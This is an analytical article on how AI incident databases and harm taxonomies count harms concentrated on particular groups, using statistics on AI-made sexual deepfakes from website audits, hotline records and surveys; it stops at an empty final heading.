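# How AI harm taxonomies and incident databases record harms concentrated on particular groups

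## AI harm taxonomies, incident databases and concentrated harm

An AI harm taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for sorting the harms or risks of AI systems. An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly hurt someone or nearly did. Researchers and regulators sort the events in a database into the categories of a taxonomy, then use the total in each category as evidence about which problems deserve attention first. Each total is the number of recorded events, not the number of people hurt, and it can hide the fact that nearly all of those people belonged to one group. This problem arises with sexual images fabricated with AI, whose victims are mostly women and girls.

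### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

People often use these four words interchangeably in everyday speech, but the size of a database depends on how it distinguishes them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) first distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might. The paper was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

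The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms but has not yet done so. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a running online list, has an example of each dated 1 December 2026. The incident is a breach of Canadian government networks by attackers with AI tools, which affected 4,600 people and organisations. The hazard is a warning from Denmark's central bank that growing use of AI raises the danger of cyberattacks on the financial sector.

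Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. In their example, the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if many people live nearby. The simplest such function multiplies probability by severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would injure 1,000 people and a one-in-ten chance of one that would injure 100 both come to ten expected injuries. Readers cannot tell from that figure who is likely to be injured.

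Perset and Aranda use "harm" to mean the injury itself, and they interpret it broadly. They count psychological harm as harm to health, and damage to a person's reputation as a breach of fundamental rights. "Use" of a system includes deliberate misuse, so a man who humiliates a colleague with an image generator has caused an AI incident even if the software produced exactly what he requested. They also accept that many small incidents can add up to a serious one, but leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

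The databases differ on near misses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition used by that database's editors, an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system and affecting people, property or the environment. The word "alleged" lets editors record an accusation before any court has ruled on it. Under this definition, Uber's self-driving cars running red lights became Incident 8. Under the definition used by the OECD, which runs a separate project, the same episode would be a hazard because nobody was harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts events that nearly caused harm, and distinguishes safety incidents from rights incidents. The broadest usage, which fits all of these projects, defines an AI incident as an event in which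 an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm.

### Categories and cases

Taxonomies and incident databases can exist separately, but the AI Incident Database combines them. Its *List of taxonomies* names three that outside groups have applied to the same collection of incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, covers the type of harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what the system was for, what technology it used and how it failed technically. The third, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers the domain of risk, whether a human or an AI caused the event, and whether it was intentional.

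One event can therefore have three quite different labels, or none. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had been classified under CSET and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures. Sorting by hand is slow, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which large language models assign the database's incidents to categories from several taxonomies.

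Four public resources come up often in work on AI harm. One collects risks, and the other three collect events.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) built the MIT AI Risk Repository by searching for published classifications of AI risk, copying out each risk with its quotation and page number, and sorting the results into domains. The repository is now part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and, according to the Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. An entry means that some author has written about a risk, so a long list under one heading is evidence of expert attention but little evidence of how often the harm occurs.

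Human editors curate the AI Incident Database (AIID), and each case has at least one published report behind it. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation, runs the database with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. The database's lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has submitted 902 of its incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to Incident 1618.

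The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page attributes it to Charlie Pownall. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open resource independent of government and industry. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains more than 2,200 incidents, all from media coverage.

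The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is by far the largest of the incident databases, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, and the one compiled by software. An OECD expert group on AI incidents started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies the stories, and language models classify them as incidents, hazards or neither. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

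These four sizes are counts of different things, so they don't show that the OECD has found twelve times as many harms as the AIID. The 1,700 are kinds of risk, the AIID's 1,618 are numbered events that include near misses, and the OECD's 19,533 mix events with warnings about the future. Slattery and colleagues appear to have confused reports with incidents when they credited the AIID with over 3,000 real-world "instances" of harm or near harm. At roughly the same time, the AIID's editors counted some 750 incidents and more than 3,000 published reports about them.

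### Concentrated harm

A harm is concentrated when its rate is much higher in one group than in the rest of the population. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 residents, 10,000 are university students. In one year, a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly freezes the accounts of 200 residents, and AI exam-monitoring software wrongly accuses 200 residents of cheating. Most of the accused are students, and the rest are people taking professional exams.

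| | Frozen accounts | False accusations of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in total | 200 | 200 |
| Victims among the 10,000 students | 20 | 180 |
| Victims among the 90,000 other residents | 180 | 20 |
| Rate among students | 2 per 1,000 | 18 per 1,000 |
| Rate among other residents | 2 per 1,000 | 0.22 per 1,000 |
| Rate ratio | 1 | 81 |

Both harms have the same total number of victims, 2 per 1,000 residents. The difference appears only after dividing the number of victims in each group by the size of that group (the denominator). The rate ratio in the last row is the rate among students divided by the rate among everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the harm is spread evenly between the two groups, while a ratio of 81 means a student was 81 times as likely as another resident to face a false accusation.

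The share of victims who belong to a group is a poorer guide to concentration, although it is much easier to find. Students were 90% of the people falsely accused. If they had also been 90% of the town, an even spread of accusations would have produced the same 180 student victims out of 200, and the rate ratio would have been 1. A share of victims can show concentration only when compared with the group's share of the population, and only if the analyst has chosen the right group. An analyst who compared the town's men with its women might have found no difference and wrongly concluded that the harm was not concentrated on any group.

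### Image-based sexual abuse as a test

Image-based sexual abuse is making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without that person's consent, whether the images are real or fabricated. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that has been fabricated or altered with AI. Two entries from November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are typical of what the databases receive. At a secondary school in Bologna, someone turned photographs of female students into pornographic images that circulated without the students' consent, and the juvenile prosecutor opened an investigation. In South Korea, a government official used generative AI to make sexual images of a female colleague, lost his job and faced legal penalties.

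One reason this abuse is a good test of how well the records capture concentrated harm is that most victims are not users of the system. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop using it, but the students in Bologna had no account to close or setting to change. Any scheme built around harm to a product's customers will have trouble classifying what happened to them.

The harm is also deliberate. Much of the vocabulary of incident reporting comes from fields that deal with failures. The AI Incident Database's introduction draws analogies with transport safety and computer system failures, and Paeth and colleagues point out that the older term "AI accidents" nominally excludes harms that people cause on purpose. A category for technical failure hardly applies when a person sets out to make a sexual image of a colleague and succeeds. But a missing safeguard can itself be considered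 a failure. The OECD's monitor lists, under 1 December 2026, a lawsuit in which New Mexico makes this argument against the AI company xAI, alleging that it ignored repeated warnings and did not put safeguards in place. On that view, a database should record the company's conduct as well as the abuser's, which it cannot do if it allows only one cause per event.

The abuse falls on groups defined by sex and age, for which every national census supplies denominators, so this is an easy case. If a database cannot show the concentration here, it is unlikely to do better with groups that are harder to identify from news reports, such as people with a disability or people in debt. Success with women and girls would prove less, because it would not automatically carry over to those groups.

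### From an event to a priority

Suppose a pupil fabricates sexual images of twelve girls at one school and shares them. People and programs make a series of decisions about the incident before it can affect any official list of priorities. Details lost early in this process are hard to recover. If the record omits the victims' sex, for example, no weighting formula can restore it. Surveys and similar sources give an outside measure of how concentrated the abuse is, because a survey might reach the girls whether or not a database records the incident.

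1. Somebody has to notice the case and accept it. The OECD's monitor relies on news outlets, so a case that the school and the families keep private never enters it.
2. An editor or a program decides what counts as one. There are twelve victims, some larger number of images and a single school, and the database may show one incident or several. Atherton cautions that even a visible cluster of cases partly reflects what the editors happened to be researching.
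3. The case gets a category, and with it a set of neighbours. The total to which it contributes may be a total for privacy, for malicious use or for something else.
4. The record describes the people harmed, in what can be called its affected-group field. The twelve may go in as girls, as children or as members of the general public.
5. Where that field is blank or too coarse, researchers sometimes go back to the original reports and code the victims themselves.
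6. Somebody assigns a severity score, a number or level for how bad the harm was, which means putting twelve humiliated girls on the same scale as a car crash or a bank fraud.
7. An analyst ranks the harm against others. Ranking by total incidents, by the rate in the worst-affected group or by totals weighted for severity can put the same harm in very different places.
8. A company, regulator or legislature compares the harm with a priority threshold, the size or kind of harm at which it treats a risk as serious enough to act on. If the threshold is a number of deaths or a sum of money, the case at the school stays under it however carefully everyone handled the earlier steps.

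## How concentrated AI image-based sexual abuse is, by four ways of measuring it

Website audits, abuse hotline records, surveys of adults and surveys of young people all provide evidence, independent of the AI incident databases, about who the victims of AI image-based sexual abuse are. Their results differ widely. When researchers searched deepfake and "celebrity leak" sites for every member of the European Parliament, women were about 18 times as likely as men to appear on them. When a polling firm asked 16,693 adults in ten countries whether anyone had made a digitally altered sexual image of them, men said yes more often than women. Both results can be right, because the methods count different people and different acts.

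### Share, rate and rate ratio

Suppose a source finds $v_w$ female and $v_m$ male victims in a population of $N_w$ women and $N_m$ men. Then

$$\text{female share of victims} = \frac{v_w}{v_w+v_m} \qquad \text{rate among women} = \frac{v_w}{N_w} \qquad \text{rate ratio} = \frac{v_w/N_w}{v_m/N_m}$$

Many sources publish only the share. A reader who knows the proportion of women in the population, $p$, can still convert a share $s$ into a rate ratio:

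$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the general population $p$ is close to one half, so the last factor is about 1 and the ratio is about $s/(1-s)$. A female share of 90% gives a ratio of 9, a share of 97% gives about 32, and a share of 99% gives 99. When the share is close to 100%, a few misclassified images could shift it by one point, which changes the ratio a lot. A very high share is therefore good evidence that a harm is concentrated, but only a rough guide to how concentrated it is.

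### Audits of websites

The best-known figure is a 2019 estimate by the company Deeptrace that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, mostly videos of actresses and female musicians. An article for EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, repeats a widely cited later estimate that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and 99% of those depict women. Both estimates count videos, so an actress who appears in a thousand of them is counted a thousand times, and neither estimate shows what proportion of a population is affected.

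Some researchers now search deepfake sites for each name on a list of people and use the list as the denominator. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, did this for the 118th Congress. According to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by ai generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), the group searched 11 sites for members' names, nicknames and abbreviations, and found that women were 70 times as likely as men to be targets. Party and region made no difference, but younger members were more often victims. The News International's *'Form of violence'* reports that the group found more than 35,000 items depicting 26 members, 25 of them women. The factor of 70 therefore rests on one man, and finding a second would have halved it even if the number of women targeted had stayed the same.

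Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, applied the same method to the European Parliament for the Berlin think tank Agora Digital Transformation. Between 26 and 30 September 2026 they searched 200 domains for the names of all 720 sitting members, using ten custom versions of Google's search engine that covered 20 domains each. They chose domains known for sexual deepfakes, for "celebrity leaks" or for covert photographs of women in public life. They downloaded no images. Instead they sorted the search results into five categories, and one member could fall into several. (A nudification tool, in the second row, is software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude.)

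| What the search result pointed to | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image, live on the site | 8 |
| A page with the member's name and portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| An active page named after the member, raw material, or a forum request for images | 11 |
| A leftover search record whose content had gone or perhaps never existed | 37 |
| A leftover search record from a domain that had been taken down, for example after a seizure | 26 |

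These numbers add up to 104, but only 50 members are behind them, 46 women and 4 men.

To turn those counts into rates, one needs to know how many women and men sit in the Parliament. Shultz and colleagues say that the 46 are roughly one in six of the women members. That implies about 276 women (46 × 6) and, out of 720, about 444 men. The calculation for any link to the audited sites is then:

- Overall rate: 50 / 720 = 6.9%
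- Rate among women: 46 / 276 = 16.7%
- Rate among men: 4 / 444 = 0.9%
- Rate ratio: 16.7% / 0.9% = 18.5

"Roughly one in six" is a rounded figure. If the true fraction were one in five and a half, the Parliament would have 253 women and the ratio would be 21. At one in six and a half, it would have 299 women and the ratio would be 16. The share of women in the Parliament affects the ratio more than this rounding does. Women were 92% of the affected members but only about 38% of the Parliament, and assuming an even split between the sexes would give a ratio of 11.5.

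The strictest definition requires a manipulated sexual image that was live on a site at the time of the search. Eight members meet it, all of them women.

- Overall rate: 8 / 720 = 1.1%
- Rate among women: 8 / 276 = 2.9%
- Rate among men: 0 / 444 = 0
- Rate ratio: undefined, because the calculation would divide by zero

The ratio can't be calculated directly because no men were affected. With one affected man, it would have been 13. Statisticians sometimes handle a zero by adding half a case to each cell, which gives a ratio of about 27 here, but that figure depends mostly on the half case added for men. It is more useful to calculate the chance that eight members picked at random would all be women, which is about 1 in 2,000.

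Changing the definition of a case therefore changes the rate among women from one in six to about one in 35, but the direction of the difference stays the same. Neither definition is clearly right. The broad one includes a woman whose official portrait sits beside an invitation to make fake nudes of her, which many people would call abuse even if nobody has made any yet. But it also includes people whose names appear only in leftover search records, and Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that some of those records may come from sites that used a politician's name merely to attract visitors. Of the 50 members, 46 had at least one leftover record (the number of women is also 46, by coincidence). The strict definition leaves out anyone whose images a site has since removed, including images on a domain that authorities seized in June 2026. The number of members ever depicted is probably between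 8 and 50.

The choice of sites also shapes the result, since a site that deals in covert photographs of women will contain few men. This method misses images posted without a name, images in private chat groups and pages that Google has not indexed. But the choice of sites does not fully explain the pattern. The EDMO article reports that many nudification tools do not work on pictures of men, so their makers built them with female targets in mind. Shultz and colleagues also cite their own earlier audit of the EU's national parliaments, which found a 33-fold gap that widened with political seniority. The three legislative audits give ratios of 18, 33 and 70, but at least two of them include so few men that the differences between these ratios mean little.

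### Hotline records

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that assesses images of child sexual abuse and works to get them taken down. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 4,586 AI-generated images that were realistic enough for UK law to treat as photographs, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. These were about 1% of the abuse images they acted on that year. Girls accounted for 97% of the AI images, compared with 98% in 2024. There are about as many boys as girls, so a 97% share corresponds to a rate ratio of about 32.

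That ratio applies to images, and the IWF warns that some children appear repeatedly and that some creators make large sets depicting the same child, so the ratio doesn't show how many girls and how many boys were victims. Some AI abuse images depict no real child, so they fall outside the definition of a sexual deepfake.

The 97% figure excludes videos and collages because, as IWF's *Sex of Children* explains, analysts do not record the sex of children in them. This mattered little in 2024, when analysts found 13 AI-generated videos. In 2025 they found 3,443, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which notes that the total depends partly on where analysts look. Images and videos together came to 8,029 criminal items. Excluding the videos and 180 collages leaves 4,406 items, or 55%, for which the IWF could report the child's sex. There is no particular reason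 to think that most of the rest show boys, but the sex figures cover a shrinking share of items as offenders move to video.

The number of images is also rising. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, and that girls appeared in 98% of those for which analysts had recorded age and sex.

Boys are the majority when victims report images to the IWF themselves. The IWF and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, through which people under 18 in the UK can report sexual images of themselves. In 2025 girls made up 77% of the children in all the abuse images the IWF's analysts assessed, AI-made or not. Boys made up 79% of the children in images reported through Report Remove, and 98% of cases involving sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's sexual images, often to get money.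 *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (IWF, 2026) put the sextortion share at 95% in 2026. Analysts who search for images find what offenders publish and trade, while reports come from children who know about an image, fear what will happen to it and are willing to ask for help.

Since 2025, young people using Report Remove have been able to say that they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026. The announcement does not break these figures down by sex, so it does not show whether boys are also the majority among children who report fabricated images.

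### Surveys of adults

Most victims never contact a hotline. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest survey of adults, in which 30.9% of people who had suffered any kind of image-based sexual abuse had told nobody about it. In mid-2023, the polling firm YouGov questioned at least 1,600 adults in each of ten countries: the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea, Spain, Poland, France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands. YouGov set quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers weighted the answers to match census figures and then weighted each country by its population, so the United States and Mexico dominate the averages.

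The survey asked about five kinds of abuse since the age of 18, including whether someone had created an image in which the respondent's face or body was digitally altered to show them "in a nude or sexual way". Overall, 8.0% said yes (9.4% of men and 6.6% of women). After statistical adjustment, women were 0.70 times as likely as men to report it (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.84), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

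Men and women reported the five kinds of abuse at nearly the same overall rate, 22.7% and 22.3%, but the results differed widely between countries. In South Korea, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported some form of abuse, while in Belgium the figures were 13.4% and 18.4%. Umbach and colleagues found that neither of two international rankings of gender inequality predicted a country's rate.

"Digitally altered" material includes much that is not made with AI, such as crude cut-and-paste jobs. The survey therefore asked people who had reported altered material whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a deepfake video of them. Adding those who said someone had shared or threatened to share one brings the total to 2.2%, a figure that the review *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) also cites. Men were a little over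 twice as likely as women to say someone had made a deepfake video of them. For sharing, the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

These answers are from 2023, when fewer than three in ten respondents knew even a little about sexual deepfakes, so today's rates are probably higher. The same review describes a more recent survey by Umbach's team in three countries, in which 3.2% of adults admitted creating, distributing or threatening to distribute AI-made sexual images of others, and 18.0% had viewed such images. The review also notes that men are consistently more likely than women to be perpetrators, and that women more often report emotional, psychological and professional harm.

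### Surveys of young people

Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 across the United States in September and October 2024. It recruited the under-18s through their parents or carers. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had created a deepfake nude of them. Over the whole sample, the rate was 7% for both males and females.

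Victimization rates differed by sex at some ages. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 10% of boys and 4% of girls reported being victims, while among 18- to 20-year-olds, 10% of women and 6% of men did. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, the rate was 5% for both sexes. The data are too limited to support explanations such as younger boys suffering from pranks and older girls from something worse. The youngest group included 146 boys and 130 girls, so its percentages represent around 15 boys and 5 girls, and the four-point gap among 18- to 20-year-olds could be due to chance. Thorn says only that the rate among younger boys needs further investigation.

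Of the 82 victims Thorn asked, about a third had told a parent or another trusted relative, and 21% had reported the person to the police. Police files would therefore be a poor measure of how common the abuse is, even if every force recorded it in the same way.

The largest estimate comes from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. According to UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25. UNICEF runs the research project with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, using nationally representative household surveys. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* gives the sample as about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and interviewers also spoke to a parent or carer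 of each child. The one in 25 is not directly comparable with Thorn's 6%, which is a lifetime rate rather than a rate for a single year.

The 1.2 million total includes both girls and boys. Even where the rate is one in 25, a national sample of 1,000 contains only about 40 victims. That is enough to estimate how common the abuse is, but a comparison of 20 or so girls with 20 or so boys would be unreliable. Researchers would need to pool data from several countries to say much about differences between girls and boys.

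### Why men report as much abuse as women

The rate ratios look like this side by side.

| Source and measure | Female | Male | Rate ratio, female to male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shultz and colleagues: any link to the audited sites | 16.7% of members | 0.9% of members | 18.5 |
| IWF: AI abuse images of children, 2025 | 97% of images | about 3% of images | about 32 |
| Umbach and colleagues: digitally altered sexual image since age 18 | 6.6% of women | 9.4% of men | 0.70 |
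| Thorn: deepfake nude, ages 13 to 20 | 7% | 7% | 1 |

The Parliament's ratio cannot hold for the whole population under the adult survey's definition. If 9.4% of men had been victims and women were 18.5 times as likely to be, 174% of women would have been victims. Even if half the men were mistaken, the figure would be 87%, which is implausible. Either the men in the survey are describing something different from what the auditors found, or the people the auditors studied are not typical of the population, or both.

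Sextortion is the explanation for the male excess in surveys with the most support from other sources, because the victims in the IWF's sextortion cases are overwhelmingly boys. An extortionist may threaten to share an image but never post it, so the victim would appear in a survey and not in an audit. In the data from Umbach and colleagues, however, the male excess is smaller for threats than for altered images, and it should be greatest for threats if sextortion were the main cause. Women were 0.86 times as likely as men to report threats and 0.70 times as likely to report an altered image. This does not rule sextortion out, since an extortionist who fabricates an image would add to both counts. But almost half the victims named a current or former partner as the perpetrator, which does not fit organised gangs targeting strangers. The IWF's sextortion figures also include real images as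 well as fakes. Sextortion probably accounts for a good part of what teenage boys report and a smaller part of what men do.

The wording of a survey question can mislead. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, surveyed teenagers and found that 13% had had an experience with a nude deepfake. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the rate was 18% for boys and 9% for girls. "Experience" included sending or receiving a fake, coming across one online, using a nudification tool or knowing someone who had used one. Boys were more likely to make the images and girls more likely to be the victims, so the higher rate for boys does not mean that more boys were victimised.

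Wording explains less of the male excess in the ten-country survey. The rate fell from 8.0% for "digitally altered" images to 1.2% for deepfake videos, but the ratio of the male rate to the female rate rose from about 1.4 to more than 2. If loose wording were the source of the excess, stricter wording should have reduced it. However, when an event is this rare, a few false reports could create a difference between groups. The gap between men and women on deepfake videos was about 0.9 percentage points, or about 70 of the 7,900 men surveyed. YouGov screened out bots and people who answered too quickly, but a small number of men ticking a box carelessly or as a joke could still produce a gap of that size.

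Umbach and colleagues raise the possibility that women are less likely to find out about the abuse. Men may share images of women privately, to bond with other men or to show off, without the women ever hearing of it. Fabrication makes this easier because the person depicted need not have posed. If men always discovered the abuse, the true rates in the survey would be equal if women discovered it about 70% of the time, which is quite plausible. But undiscovered abuse cannot fully explain the gap between the survey's ratio and the Parliament's, for the reason given above.

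One way around the problem is to ask the people who make the images, because they know whom they targeted. In Thorn's survey, 24 respondents admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. When asked the sex of the people depicted, 74% said female and 25% said male, with more than one answer allowed. This suggests a female-to-male ratio of about three, well above the ratios from surveys of victims and well below those from audits. With only 24 creators, the estimate is tentative, but larger surveys could ask the same question.

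The remaining explanation is that audits look mainly at public figures. Members of parliament have political enemies, many photographs online and names that strangers search for. A general survey of about 8,500 women will include few such people, and Europe's parliamentarians would hardly change a population rate even if all of them were victims. This is a strong reason not to apply the ratio of 18.5 to ordinary women. But it does not explain why the IWF's images are mostly of girls, since most of those children are presumably not famous.

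The audits and the IWF's analysts both count images that people have published or traded, whereas surveys count experiences that respondents know about, including an image that a former partner kept on a phone. There is strong evidence that sexual deepfakes in circulation are heavily concentrated on women and girls. Among all people who know that someone has made a fake sexual image of them, the best survey data show no excess of female victims and some excess of male ones. The 99% figure therefore does not describe all victims, but the surveys don't show that the abuse is ungendered, because the deepfakes in circulation mostly depict women and girls, and women report greater harm.

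### Other groups

Age is the second-best-documented risk factor, after sex. In the ten-country survey, about a third of adults under 35 reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, compared with 13.4% of those aged 50 to 64. The question covered everything since age 18, so older people had more years in which the abuse could have happened. Part of the difference may therefore come from younger adults having grown up with phone cameras.

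LGBTQ+ respondents to the same survey, a large group of 1,675 people, were 1.88 times as likely as others to report abuse (38.5% against 20.5%). There was no significant difference between LGBTQ+ men and LGBTQ+ women. Comparing men with women would miss this concentration. These figures cover every kind of image-based abuse, and the evidence for AI-made images is much weaker. Thorn's rate was 8% for LGBTQ+ teenagers and 5% for other teenagers, but the LGBTQ+ group had only 77 people, so the 8% represents about six of them. *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, lists LGBTQI+ people among the main targets of mass-distributed deepfakes, including those made with X's chatbot Grok, but gives no rate.

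Transgender and non-binary people may face an even higher risk, but both surveys included too few of them to measure it. The ten-country survey had 93 non-binary respondents and Thorn's had 55 in its gender-minority group, and the researchers left both groups out of their comparisons by gender. The samples for other groups are also limited. Umbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people with a disability were more likely to report digitally altered sexual images, and several in which racial and ethnic minorities reported more image-based abuse of other kinds. Internet Matters says that vulnerable children were more likely than others to have engaged with a nude deepfake, but its broad definition counts bystanders and users as well as victims.

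For sex workers, there are individual accounts but no rates. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a woman who is used to posting sexual pictures of herself and felt betrayed when she found altered ones. Her case is hard for a survey or hotline to classify, because people who see a fake sexual image of a sex worker may assume that she made it herself. Performers in pornography can also be victims when a deepfake puts another person's face on their body, but an audit that searches by name can find only the person whose face was used.

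## Which events enter the databases and what counts as one incident

AI incident databases collect cases from the news, unlike website audits and surveys, which start with a set of people and look for victims among them. A case normally enters a database only after a journalist has written about it and an editor or a program has accepted the story. Each entry is an event, which can have one victim or thousands.

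### From news story to entry

Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database (AIID), although its lead editor has submitted about half of the incidents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. (Sean McGregor directs the organisation that runs the database.) The submitter enters the article as a report (a piece of evidence). An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident or creates a new numbered one, writing its title and a description of about 500 characters. Editors prefer to base a new incident on a public document, such as a court filing, and will use a social media post if nothing better exists, but most of the material is news coverage.

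A new incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. Editors judge the causal role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts its power, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. Even a short-lived injury to someone's reputation can count as harm, so editors are unlikely to reject a case of fake nudes at a school as too minor.

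The AIID classifies a report that describes a danger but no event as an "issue", roughly equivalent to the OECD's "hazard". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue two years after the database's launch, because the definition of an incident required a harm that had happened or nearly happened.

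Two of the rules have a large effect on how sexual deepfakes are recorded. The first classifies a study that finds a pattern without identifying particular events as an issue rather than an incident. UNICEF's estimate of how many children are victims therefore cannot be an incident, although a case at a single school can be. The second requires that fabricated media was used or distributed in the real world and that some harm resulted. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself has committed image-based sexual abuse, but he has probably not caused an AI incident until he shows it to someone or she finds out.

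The AIAAIC Repository also relies on media coverage. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) describes it as crowdsourced, and the repository's full name includes "controversies" as well as incidents. Some of the 202 privacy and ethics cases that the study drew from it involved confirmed harm, while others had only prompted a government investigation or public criticism. A case can apparently enter this repository without the specific harm or near miss that an AIID editor would look for.

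Software does all the routine selection for the OECD's monitor, although the OECD is developing a way for people to submit cases. Event Registry, the news service that supplies the articles, first groups those about the same occurrence into one event. Among the events that involve AI, a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies each of the rest as an incident, a hazard or neither. The models also classify the individual articles, and each event takes the majority label, so an event with two articles about a hazard and one about an incident is recorded as a hazard. The system processes about 1,000 events a day, and the OECD gives two different figures for how many it classifies as incidents or hazards, about 10 and about 30.

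### Merging and variants

AIID editors treat further coverage of an event as more reports on the same incident. Atherton and McGregor specify that a second newspaper article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response does not create a new incident. Long-running harms are harder to count. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count the whole scandal as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate one, and Paeth and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing.

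The AIID defines a variant as a distinct event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* page, the database groups variants under the first reported incident instead of listing them separately. Suppose a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice, a newspaper reports it, and the chatbot later gives fifty other users nearly the same advice. The database could count all of this as one incident with fifty variants.

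Recording repeated failures as variants of an existing incident saves work, since editors must research and classify each new incident, and a system with millions of users can repeat a failure thousands of times. A variant also needs no coverage outside the database, so a teacher, for example, could in principle add a case that journalists missed. But neither Incident 1329, the main entry on sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, nor the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1014*, about fake nudes of students in Malta, lists any variants.

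The variant rule seldom suits sexual deepfakes because it requires both events to involve the same system, and the tool the abuser used may be unknown. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link the two events as related incidents. They also allow a separate incident when merging would hide differences in who was involved, where the events happened or how institutions responded. Their October 2026 revision adds that an editor may record both a wider campaign and a single event within it if each is useful alone, but should not create an entry for every post, image or target.

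The way a journalist reports a case can determine whether it counts as one incident or several, even before a database editor sees it. The Malta entry covers students aged 12 to 20 at schools across the country and is based on a single article in the *Times of Malta*. If the newspaper had written about each school separately, the database might have recorded several incidents.

The OECD's software compares the summary of each new event with those of existing entries, picks out the ten most similar, and uses a language model to decide whether the new event belongs with any of them. The software can add articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for weeks can enter the monitor several times.

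### Westfield High School

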